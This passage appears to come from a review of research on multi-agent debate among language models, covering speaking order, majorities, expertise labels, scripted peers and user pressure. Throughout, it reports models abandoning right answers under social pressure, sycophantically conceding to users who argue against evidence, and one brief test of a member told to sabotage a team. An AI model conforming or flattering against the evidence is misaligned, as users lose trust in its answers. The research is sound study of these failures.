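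Voting has another advantage when the models are unequal, because it can give the stronger model's answer more weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's measured accuracy, voting's lead over debate grew from 1.0 to 1.4 points for teams of three different models, and from 2.2 to 3.4 points for teams made from two models, where one weak member counts for more.

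## How speaking order, majorities and known expertise decide who gives way

A vote can give the stronger model's answer a fixed extra weight. In a discussion, the weight of its answer depends on how readily each model gives way. Even with the same models and questions, that can change depending on which model speaks first, how many models share an answer, and whether the models know which of them is the best.

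### The advantage of speaking first

Xu and colleagues tested mixed panels of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They ran each panel with the stronger model speaking first in every round, and again with it speaking last. The stronger model was either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the newer Gemini 3 Flash, and each was paired in turn with five weaker models that scored between 36% and 44% alone. The panels answered about 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks, on subjects ranging from algebra to graduate-level science.

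The stronger model's influence is the share of initial disagreements that ended on its answer. When it spoke first, its influence was 79.8% and the panel's accuracy was 68.8%. When it spoke last, these were 58.8% and 66.4%. The table gives the figures for each stronger model in percent, averaged over its five partners and the four benchmarks.

| Stronger model | Its accuracy alone | Panel accuracy, stronger last | Panel accuracy, stronger first | Influence, stronger last | Influence, stronger first |
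|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 48.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 69.5 | 86.8 |
| Both | 62.3 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 79.8 |

Speaking order mattered far more in some panels. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 80% of its disagreements with two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last.

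Speaking order changed the panel's accuracy much less than it changed influence. About 45% of the questions counted toward influence, so a 21-point difference means the order decided which side won on roughly nine questions in a hundred. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 points, presumably because both sides were wrong in many of these disagreements and the weaker side was right in some.

One debate from the study shows how a panel can lose a right answer when the model that has it speaks last. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal piece that locks a wheel to its shaft. Answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two copies of Flash-Lite that had chosen the thickness of the key, it agreed with them immediately and never mentioned its own answer, so the weaker models had no chance to learn from it.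 All three kept the wrong answer to the end.

Speaking order affected the stronger model's influence less when that model was further ahead. Xu and colleagues estimate that each extra point of capability gap added 0.90 points to its influence when it spoke last and about 0.52 when it spoke first. Speaking last therefore reduced its influence by about 25 points where the gap was 11 points, and by about 17 where the gap was 31. The loss in accuracy did not shrink in the same way. A model that is further ahead loses fewer disagreements by speaking last, but its answer is more likely to have been right in each one it loses. Because all the panels used one of two stronger models, this analysis is largely a comparison between those two.

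When the stronger model speaks last, it also has to respond to two weaker models that have usually just agreed with each other. When it speaks first, the second weaker model may have to respond to two models that both support the stronger model's answer. Xu and colleagues did not pair the stronger model with a single weaker one or have it speak between the two, so their results don't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of a majority.

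When all the models answer at once, a different order effect works in the opposite direction. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten copies of a model answer independently and changed only the order in which each copy then read the answers. The last answers had the most weight. Putting the right ones last raised accuracy by 22.8 points for a small Qwen model on logic questions, and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. This requires knowing the right answers, so the researchers also tried putting the most common answer last, which gave smaller gains. In a panel with two weaker models, that method would often put the weaker models' answer last.

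These two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' models had all committed to an answer before speaking order could affect them, whereas in Xu and colleagues' debates, the order also determined which answers the models first wrote down.

A very different task gives some support for letting the stronger model speak first. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models a maze to solve together. Each model saw only half of the cells, and both had to agree on every move. A pair scored 1 if it reached the goal, and otherwise its score depended on how close it got. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the cells it couldn't see. In an example where it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style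 and planned only a few moves ahead.

A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker models finish the maze on their own. When o3 instead joined partway through, it helped less the longer the weaker models had already talked. Neither model could see the whole maze, so this measures coordination rather than persuasion, but o3 still had more effect when it spoke first than when it joined later.

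### Telling the stronger model to hold its ground

Xu and colleagues next tried to help the stronger model while still having it speak last. They used prompts based on agreeableness, a personality trait that psychologists associate with cooperating and accommodating others. The low-agreeableness prompt told the model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. This is close to a direct instruction not to give way, so its effect is weak evidence about personality.

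This prompt raised the stronger model's influence by 9.6 points and the panel's accuracy by 1.64. In the debate about the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash now kept its answer and pointed out that the size of the shaft determines the thickness of the key. Both copies of Flash-Lite switched to the right answer in the next round. The opposite prompt, which told the stronger model to accommodate the others and favor compromise, lowered its influence by 11.1 points and the panel's accuracy by 5.1.

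The prompt raised accuracy by 3.0 points in panels with Gemini 3 Flash but by only 0.3 points in panels with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it raised the two models' influence by similar amounts (about 10 and 9 points). A model that keeps its answer when others disagree helps its panel only to the extent that it is right more often than they are. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than its partners by 31 points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 11.

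Xu and colleagues argue that the stronger model should have more influence, but not as much as possible. The table shows the evidence as percentages.

| Speaking order and instructions | Stronger model's influence | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger last, no instruction | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Stronger last, told to resist | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Stronger last, told to resist; weaker models told to accommodate | 71.4 | 67.2 |
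| Stronger first, no instruction | 79.8 | 68.8 |

Telling the weaker models to accommodate as well gave the stronger model more influence but made the panel less accurate. A likely reason is that the weaker models then gave up some correct answers. If the stronger model won every disagreement, the weaker models could never correct it. But the accuracy difference between the second and third rows is only 0.9 points, and Xu and colleagues report no significance test for it. The stronger model had the most influence in the panels where it spoke first, and those panels were also the most accurate, so the data don't show a level of influence above which accuracy falls.

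Some of the changes may come from adding any personality prompt at all. Xu and colleagues also told models to argue either assertively or cautiously, and both instructions reduced the influence of the side that received them by 3 to 4 points. Telling the weaker models to be agreeable reduced their influence by 3.8 points, so agreeableness itself may not have caused the drop. The stronger model's gain is harder to explain this way, because the assertive and cautious prompts both reduced influence.

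The wording of the instruction also matters. For one pair, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, Xu and colleagues replaced the detailed instruction with a simple request to assume low agreeableness. The panel scored 74.2%, compared with 74.4% without either prompt. Letting the stronger model speak first is simpler, and on average it worked slightly better than the detailed instruction.

### Right and wrong majorities

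Logic puzzles let researchers follow each model's answer step by step. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* uses puzzles in which every character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. In one example, Violet claims that the number of spies is odd, Uma claims that Violet is lying, and Xavier claims that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. A hint adds that there is exactly one spy, so Violet is telling the truth and Uma is lying. Since Violet isn't a knave, Xavier's claim is true only if he is a knave. He therefore can't be a knight, because his claim would be false, or a knave, because his claim would be true. He must be the spy, which makes Uma the knave and Violet the knight.

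Most panels had three models of different ability. Each model first assigned a role to every character. The panel then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model could revise its whole solution. A vote decided each character's role, and a more capable model broke ties.

Every model stayed right in more than 97% of the cases where it began in a right majority. Two of the stronger models escaped a wrong majority only about a third of the time, and the weaker Gemini-2.5-flash-lite almost never did. How often a model escaped also depended on its teammates.

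Social pressure is only part of the reason these rates are low. A model in a wrong majority starts with the wrong answer itself, and if all three models agree, none of them has the right answer to offer. Some of the stronger models' advantage may therefore come from being better at finding their own mistakes. A model in the minority was more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so the models also had some tendency to keep their first answers.

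It was uncommon for a model to overcome a wrong majority, but this had the strongest positive association with the panel's final accuracy. The association was stronger in larger puzzles. Having a stronger model in the minority made agreement less likely but had no significant effect on accuracy.

The study found no significant effect of "debate order", which here means the order in which the panel discussed the characters in the puzzle. This is different from the order in which the models spoke, so the result does not contradict Xu and colleagues.

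To test whether models benefit from good arguments, the researchers also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Models that followed highly rated arguments ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. In puzzles with eight characters, when GPT-5-mini gave a sound argument, its teammates ended up right in 80% of cases, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini gave one. The researchers conclude that weaker models are less able to recognize a good argument.

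The makeup of the panels supports this interpretation. GPT-5-mini's panel contained two weaker models, Qwen-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, while GPT-4.1-mini's included the much stronger Gemini-2.5-flash. The difference between 80% and 93% therefore probably comes from the receivers rather than the speakers. The same pattern would lower reception when the receiver is weak, as with Llama-1B in the single-peer experiments.

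The 90% figure is less informative because DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution, and an argument could get the highest rating only if the model had also acted correctly. Arguments for the right answer were therefore more likely to get high ratings, and following them would naturally lead to right answers.

Debate appears to help a lot on these puzzles. The share of individual solutions that were completely right rose from 35.3% to 77.1% with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight. However, each model revised its solution after every character, and there was no control in which models revised without debating, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes they would have found alone.

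### Telling the models who knows best

In most debates, the models don't know how accurate their peers are. When Batra and colleagues attached descriptions to peers' messages, a stated track record moved the receiving model's preference more than a professional title did, in all three models they tested. That is reasonable, since a record of right answers is more direct evidence of accuracy than a title.

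Titles can still affect which model gives way when nothing else separates the two. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two models rate the sentiment of movie reviews, see each other's rating and then revise their own. When both were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the copy labeled "junior trainee" moved its rating toward its partner's in 59% of trials, and the copy labeled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%.

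Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which he treats as the less capable model. GPT-3.5-turbo gave way in about 78% of trials whatever its label. GPT-4.1-nano gave way in only 37% when it had the senior label, but when GPT-3.5-turbo had that label, both gave way about 75% of the time. The senior label thus made the stronger model more resistant without making the weaker one more compliant. This is only one pair, so the result may reflect how easily GPT-3.5-turbo changes its ratings. The task also doesn't measure which model is right.

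The opposite approach is to hide who wrote each answer. According to *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), this reduces both harmful and helpful changes of answer, but the harmful ones more. Hiding identities would also conceal a peer's track record, which a weaker model could use to decide when to give way.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether a team makes use of an expert. Teams of four models with no assigned roles talked freely for four rounds, speaking in a new random order each round. Each model then gave a final answer on its own, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

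One set of tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by their value for survival when stranded on the moon or adrift at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the information behind the official ranking. The others, copies of GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to rely on their training.

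Pappu and colleagues distinguish between identifying an expert and using their expertise. A team has a problem with identification if its answer improves once it learns who the expert is, and a problem with using expertise if its answer is then still worse than the expert's. The table gives the average error, measured as the total number of places by which items are out of position, so lower is better.

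| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded on the moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Adrift at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference. The prompt told the team to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for clear reasons, yet the team's error remained about 10 places higher than the expert's. When all four models had the expert's information, they did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did not cause the gap. An automatic search for a better prompt produced one that told the models to copy the expert exactly. In that test, it reduced the team's error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert's error alone was 13.6.

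These results are good evidence that a team can fail to use an expert it has identified, but the expert's advantage was private information rather than greater capability. The others couldn't work out what it knew, and they may have had little way to check its claims. By contrast, a weaker model can sometimes check a stronger model's solution to a math problem.

### The best model or the best answer to each question

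The shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% that Pappu and colleagues emphasize come from a second set of experiments, in which teams of four different models answered questions from five benchmarks. The researchers chose the expert separately for each question, naming a model that had answered correctly before the discussion. If several had, they chose one at random, and if none had, they chose the model with the highest overall accuracy. The shortfall therefore measures how far the team fell below a score that counts every question on which at least one model was right. The table compares this baseline with the more familiar one of the best single model, in percent.

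| Questions | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

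The shortfall almost disappears on four of the five benchmarks when the teams are compared with the best single model. Teams that did not know who the expert was scored 0.5 to 2 points lower on these, well within the margin of error for 100 questions. On MATH-500 they scored 10.5 points lower, but this large gap was specific to free discussion. When the same models debated in the format Du and colleagues introduced, they scored 70%, 3.5 points below the best model.

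The stricter measure produces a shortfall even when a team does no harm. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right on 96% of questions, so a team that matches their individual 80% has a shortfall of 17%. To reach 96%, the team would have to know which model to trust on every question. The measure also counts lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions as expertise.

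On the benchmarks, the shortfall of up to 41.1% comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, so it is also wrong to say that teams fell short by that much "even when told who the expert is." Teams that were told fell short by at most 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But they had help that no real team would have, since the choice of expert depended on the answer key.

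Whether teams had more trouble identifying the expert or using the expert's knowledge depended on the task. Identifying the expert was the larger problem on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, where telling teams who the expert was closed between 55% and 80% of the gap to the stricter measure. Using the expert's knowledge was the larger problem on MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the survival tasks.

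Discussion did better than a plain vote on all five benchmarks, unlike in the experiments of Choi and Ferreira and their colleagues. The difference was greatest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates between 12.5% and 15%, so a vote that gave each model equal weight lost most of GPT-5's advantage and scored 14%. Discussion scored 28%, presumably because GPT-5 persuaded some of the others. Discussion took many more model calls than the vote, whereas asking GPT-5 alone would have taken one call and been just as accurate.

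### Compromise and larger teams

To find out why the teams in the ranking tasks didn't follow their expert, Pappu and colleagues had a model classify what each member did in the discussions. In one exchange about the moon, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits already controlled the temperature. Another member acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

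Teams whose members proposed more compromises tended to fall further short of their expert's performance on the moon task (a correlation of 0.55) and the student president task (0.69). Teams that deferred to the expert more often tended to come closer to it, and teams tended to do worse when the expert was more willing to accommodate the others. On the sea task, the correlations pointed the same way but were not significant. Compromise may not always be the cause, since teams that disagreed more at the start would have had more to compromise on and further to go to match the expert.

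A team can compromise this way on a ranking because it has intermediate positions, such as eighth place for the heater. A multiple-choice question has no answer halfway between B and D, so the nearest equivalent is for the stronger model to adopt the others' answer for the sake of agreement. Xu and colleagues' accommodating prompt encouraged this and reduced accuracy. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise too readily, but they didn't compare their models with versions that lacked this training.

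Larger teams fell further short of their expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on the three ranking tasks and found that team size correlated with the shortfall at 0.32 to 0.59, even when the team knew who the expert was. They call this the dilution of expertise. But every team had only one expert, who made up half of a team of two and an eighth of a team of eight. The results therefore show the effect of adding members who know less, and leave open whether larger teams would also fall further short if the proportion of experts stayed the same.

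Dilution can also protect a team. When one member was instructed to sabotage the survival rankings, the team's results were barely worse. This test had only three runs per condition, and the other members had no special information to lose. Models face much more pressure in experiments where several scripted peers all give the same wrong answer.

### Why some panels beat their stronger member

Xu and colleagues' panels scored 4.1 points above their stronger model when that model spoke last and 6.5 points above it when it spoke first. Pappu and colleagues' teams scored on average 3.0 points below their best single model when no expert was named. Measured against the same baseline, the two results are much closer than they look when stated as a gain of 4 points and a loss of 41%, but they still differ.

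Most of the remaining difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Panels with that model scored 9.0 points above it when it spoke last and 10.9 points above it when it spoke first. Panels with Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.8 points below that model when it spoke last and 2.0 points above it when it spoke first, much like Pappu and colleagues' results on most benchmarks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may have gained so much because the test of the model alone was unusually hard. Alone, it had one attempt, while the panel had twelve turns, four of them its own. The prompt also asked for the answer first and a very brief justification afterward, so the model had to answer before writing any visible working. In a debate, it could read the justifications from earlier turns before answering again, which gave it some of the benefit of working through the problem in writing. Weaker partners could provide this benefit,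 but the model might also get it from rereading its own earlier justifications.

Another possible explanation is that the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and its partners was smaller, so its partners were more likely to be right on questions it missed. The closely matched panels in earlier experiments also suggest this. Xu and colleagues had no self-revision control to separate the two explanations. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best speaking order scored two points higher than a single answer but took eleven more messages per question.

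## Tests with scripted peers: is a model easier to mislead than to correct?

In a debate between real models, an experimenter can't choose when the peer is right. The peer tends to make mistakes on hard questions, where the model reading its answer is also likely to be wrong, and it may give weaker explanations for wrong answers than for right ones. Many researchers therefore write the peer's messages themselves, so that they can show a model the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another, with the same wording, and count how often it follows each.

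*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) traces the method to the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch asked participants to judge the length of a line after a room of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. In tests of language models, a few lines of text can replace the actors.

A scripted peer has no accuracy of its own, so there is no capability gap to measure, and its messages contain nothing that only a better model could have produced. The experimenter also decides how often the peers are wrong, which in a real panel depends on the models. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) partly makes up for these limits by giving its simulated peers a history of earlier answers, which the receiver can use to judge their reliability. Most scripted tests provide no such history.

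### Six peers who all agree

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, covering logic puzzles, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then read one-line answers from six named people, such as "I think this answer is (B)," and answered again. In one condition all six gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, the baseline, three were right and the other three each chose a different wrong option.

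Peers that unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the corruption rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers that unanimously gave the right answer raised the recovery rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to mislead a model than to correct it. The table gives the rates for each model in percent.

| Model | Corruption, mixed peers | Corruption, all peers wrong | Recovery, mixed peers | Recovery, all peers right |
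|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Qwen followed nearly any unanimous group and Gemma hardly ever did, so the average is not representative of either. The conclusion also depends on whether one compares final rates or increases over the baseline. Qwen followed right groups slightly more often than wrong ones, and Mistral's recovery rate rose by more than its corruption rate did. Only Llama and Gemma were easier to mislead on both measures.

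### How much of the difference comes from the design

The mixed group is a biased baseline because it gives the right answer three votes and each wrong answer only one. This helps models keep right answers and correct wrong ones, so corruption starts low and recovery starts high, which exaggerates the difference between the two increases. Qwen corrected 55.6% of its mistakes with the mixed group, so six right peers could add at most 44 points to its recovery rate, while six wrong peers could add up to 96 points to its corruption rate.

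A condition in which all six peers said they were unsure comes closer to a neutral baseline. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama and Mistral changed about 44%. Qu and colleagues don't report how many of these changes were recoveries and how many corruptions, so the figures can't serve as a self-revision control.

Qu and colleagues themselves raise two further doubts. The questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. The peers also gave no reasons for their answers, and an answer without reasons may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to help it solve a problem it has failed.

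Their data allow a comparison at the same difficulty, using only questions the models first got wrong. On these, the models switched to a unanimous group's answer more than half the time whether the group was right (52.7%) or wrong (56.8%). The second figure probably understates the pull of wrong groups, because the group's option must sometimes have been the model's own first answer, which left nothing to switch to. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole asymmetry.

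A larger test found instead that models were easier to correct than to mislead. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed 23 open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, the answers of four scripted "AI assistants," again without reasons. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts, with no answer options). Figures are percentages averaged over the models.

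| Questions | Right answers dropped for a wrong group's answer | Wrong answers corrected by a right group |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.8 | 59.1 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA | 71.0 | 95.1 |

The questions that the models first got wrong were presumably harder here too, yet the models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on all three sets. Difficulty may even make correction easier, because a model with low confidence in its answer should be more likely to change it. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models adopted a group's wrong answer far more often in subjects where their accuracy was low (a correlation of −0.92).

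Differences in model size and in prompts may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation. Hussain and Nielbo asked the question afresh alongside the peers' answers, so the model saw no earlier answer of its own to defend.

With real peers, too, the receivers in Nilayam and colleagues' study usually accepted right corrections more readily than wrong ones, although Wynn and colleagues' groups lost more right answers than they gained. A real peer shows its reasoning, which may reveal its mistakes. But a real model's mistakes are also more likely to be tempting, whereas both scripted studies used a more or less random wrong option on multiple-choice questions.

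### When a unanimous group deserves to be followed

Corruption by a unanimous group does little damage if unanimous groups are rarely wrong. Suppose six peers independently answer two-option questions, and each is right 60% of the time. All six are right on 4.7% of questions and all six are wrong on 0.4%, so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. Suppose the receiver is also right 60% of the time, and its corruption and recovery rates are the averages from Qu and colleagues' unanimous conditions. On every 100 questions where its peers agree, it would gain about 19 right answers and lose about 3, so following them is sensible even though its corruption rate is higher than its recovery rate.

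Real models share many of their errors, so they are unanimously wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) let groups of 6 to 24 models revise their answers after seeing one another's. Groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run, while groups that began mostly wrong reached one in 0% to 36%. Adding more models made no difference. Mixed groups scored 60% to 66% on a set of common misconceptions, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. An unequal panel is most at risk when its weaker members share a mistake that the stronger one has avoided.

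A single dissenter helps if it has the right answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, models gave up 22.8% of their right MMLU answers when four peers agreed on a wrong one, but only 15.3% when one of the four gave the right answer instead. A dissenter that gave a different wrong answer had no reliable effect, so the models were evidently responding to what the dissenter said, not just to the break in unanimity.

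### Titles, reasoning and second thoughts

Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director." In a mixed group, one title raised corruption from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered recovery from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the group was unanimous, a title changed either rate by only two or three percentage points.

Qu and colleagues also increased the number of titled peers from one to five, while the untitled peers backed the opposing answer. The share of answers that moved to the titled peers' option rose by about 30 points when that option was right and 28 when it was wrong. They attribute this to authority, but an option backed by five titled peers also has five of the six votes, so the majority could have produced the same rise. Because the right and wrong sides trade places in this comparison, no baseline favors either one, and the models show little sign of being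 easier to mislead than to correct.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced corruption by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also reduced recovery with unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because they include groups with a titled peer. Qu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the reasoning they had written for their first answer, which was still in the conversation and supported that answer whether it was right or wrong.

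Asking the models to reflect after they had seen the peers' responses and answered again lowered corruption to 41.2% and recovery to 33.4%. Reflection reversed 48% of the corruptions and 30% of the recoveries, so it slightly favored correct answers, but it mostly returned models to their first answers.

Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with other prompts. On MMLU, when models were told to reconsider the question on its own merits, they kept 7.9 points more of their right answers, but recovery fell by 15.3 points. To avoid this, Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction, which told the model to change its answer only if it could identify a specific reason why its peers were right. With that instruction, models kept 4.9 points more of their right answers, and recovery fell by 10.7 points.

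Step-by-step reasoning was the exception, at least on MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It raised the share of right answers kept from 70.7% to 77.9% and recovery from 62.9% to 72.5% on those subjects. On subjects that depend on recalling facts, it changed neither by much. These models saw the peers' answers before they started reasoning and had no earlier reasoning to stay consistent with, which may be why they did not persist in their first mistakes as Qu and colleagues' models did.

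Hu proposes a reason most such prompts fail. A change of answer is a corruption exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks corruptions but allows recoveries must distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, output probabilities and internal activity predict whether its first answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six families of models scored between 0.64 and 0.89, and scores did not improve as Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

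However, Hu's peers gave no reasons. A model gets new evidence about its first answer from an argument it can check or from its own calculation.

### Newer and stronger receivers

Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the more accurate ones gave up fewer right answers on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64) but also accepted fewer corrections (−0.42). A model's size made no difference to how many right answers it gave up, and its release year was a poor guide. Qwen3.6-35B and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B were both released in 2026, but Qwen gave up 3.4% of its right answers and Granite gave up 21.5%. Yi-1.5-34B, from 2024, gave up the smallest share, 1.8%.

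*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models, including two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, respond to pressure from a simulated user. For each model, the test used only questions that the model answered the same way four times, up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. Without giving any argument, the user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. In one version the user disagreed up to three times, more forcefully each time, and in another the user repeated "No, the answer is [answer]" up to five times. The table shows how often each model gave in, as a percentage.

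| Model | Disagreement, user wrong | Disagreement, user right | Repetition, user wrong | Repetition, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0 | 46.0 | 24.7 | 82.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7 | 83.0 | 69.3 | 91.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5 | 83.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3 | 79.1 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
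| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Basta and colleagues also had users claim expertise or cite a textbook. In 26 of the 28 combinations of four kinds of pressure and seven models, users who were right persuaded the model more often than users who were wrong. These results do not support the idea that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct.

The GPT-6 models were much better than the others at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Under plain disagreement, Luna Pro was 14 times as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one, and Luna was 11 times as likely. For the other models, the factor was between 1.0 and 1.6. Both GPT-6 models were therefore above the break-even factor of five from the earlier illustration, but their factors fell to between three and four when the user kept repeating the answer.

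Asking a model to check its work does not explain these corrections. When the user said only "Please double-check your answer," GPT-6 Luna changed none of its right answers and 2.8% of its wrong ones. It apparently could recognize the right answer only after someone else had given it.

The GPT-6 models' advantage may be smaller on questions they are less certain about, which the screening removed. The table also doesn't show that size protects a model, because Llama, with 70 billion parameters, gave in more than the smallest Ministral. Again, an instruction that made a model harder to mislead also made it harder to correct. When Basta and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to change its answer only on evidence that survived a re-check, the rate at which it gave in to users who claimed expertise fell from 6.7% to 0.7% when the user was wrong, and from 61% to 32% when the user was right.

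A reliable outside check had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's code. Llama, which had given up nearly every right answer under pressure, never changed an address without that confirmation. Following a rule is easier than judging a disputed answer, but the contrast suggests models give in less when they can rely on an outside check.

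### A more capable persuader

Tests in which the user offers no argument can't show whether a stronger peer is more persuasive. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) varied the model that does the arguing. That model played a user who argued one side of a topic with an assistant over five turns in Brazilian Portuguese, and another model judged the assistant's final position. The 38 topics included the death penalty, pension reform, vaccines and climate change.

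The researchers selected about 200 cases in which an assistant took a side when talking to an undecided user, then had a persuader argue the opposite side. As the persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the assistant's position in 71.0% of cases, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59.3%, and Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model, in 58.6%. When the assistant started out neutral, the rates were 83.6%, 80.9% and 77.3%.

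Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the persuader's ability matters only when there is an existing opinion to overcome, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. The gap between the strongest and weakest persuader was 12.4 points for assistants with an existing opinion and 6.3 points for neutral ones. If the conversations are treated as independent, the first gap is more than twice its standard error and the second is about one standard error, but the difference between the two gaps is well within the margin of error. The results do support the simpler conclusion that a stronger model is somewhat better at changing an existing opinion.

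The choice of assistant mattered much more than the choice of persuader. Llama 4 Maverick gave way to Opus every time, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave way to any of the three persuaders in 6% to 27% of cases. Haiku is one of the smaller assistants in the study, so resistance to argument probably depends more on training than on size.

Most of these topics have no agreed right answer, so changing sides isn't necessarily a mistake. A few do have one, and some assistants still conceded to users who argued against the evidence on vaccines, climate change or evolution. Opus and Kimi kept to the evidence on most of the scientific topics.

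### How far a user resembles a peer

In many debates, the receiving model gets a peer's answer as text in the user's turn, so the debate is similar in form to a conversation with a user. A user who insists without giving arguments also resembles LLaMA in its debates with ChatGPT. But a user who says "Please change your answer" is making a request, which may invite sycophancy, whereas a real peer normally supplies a solution that the model can inspect.

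Soffer and colleagues tested whether labeling peers as human or AI changes how often models adopt their wrong answers. Twelve open models read the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. They adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when the label was "AI assistant" and 11.8% when it was "human participant." The difference between human and unlabeled peers was not significant, so calling a peer human did not make models more deferential. However, these humans were presented as fellow participants in a study, not as the person the model was serving.

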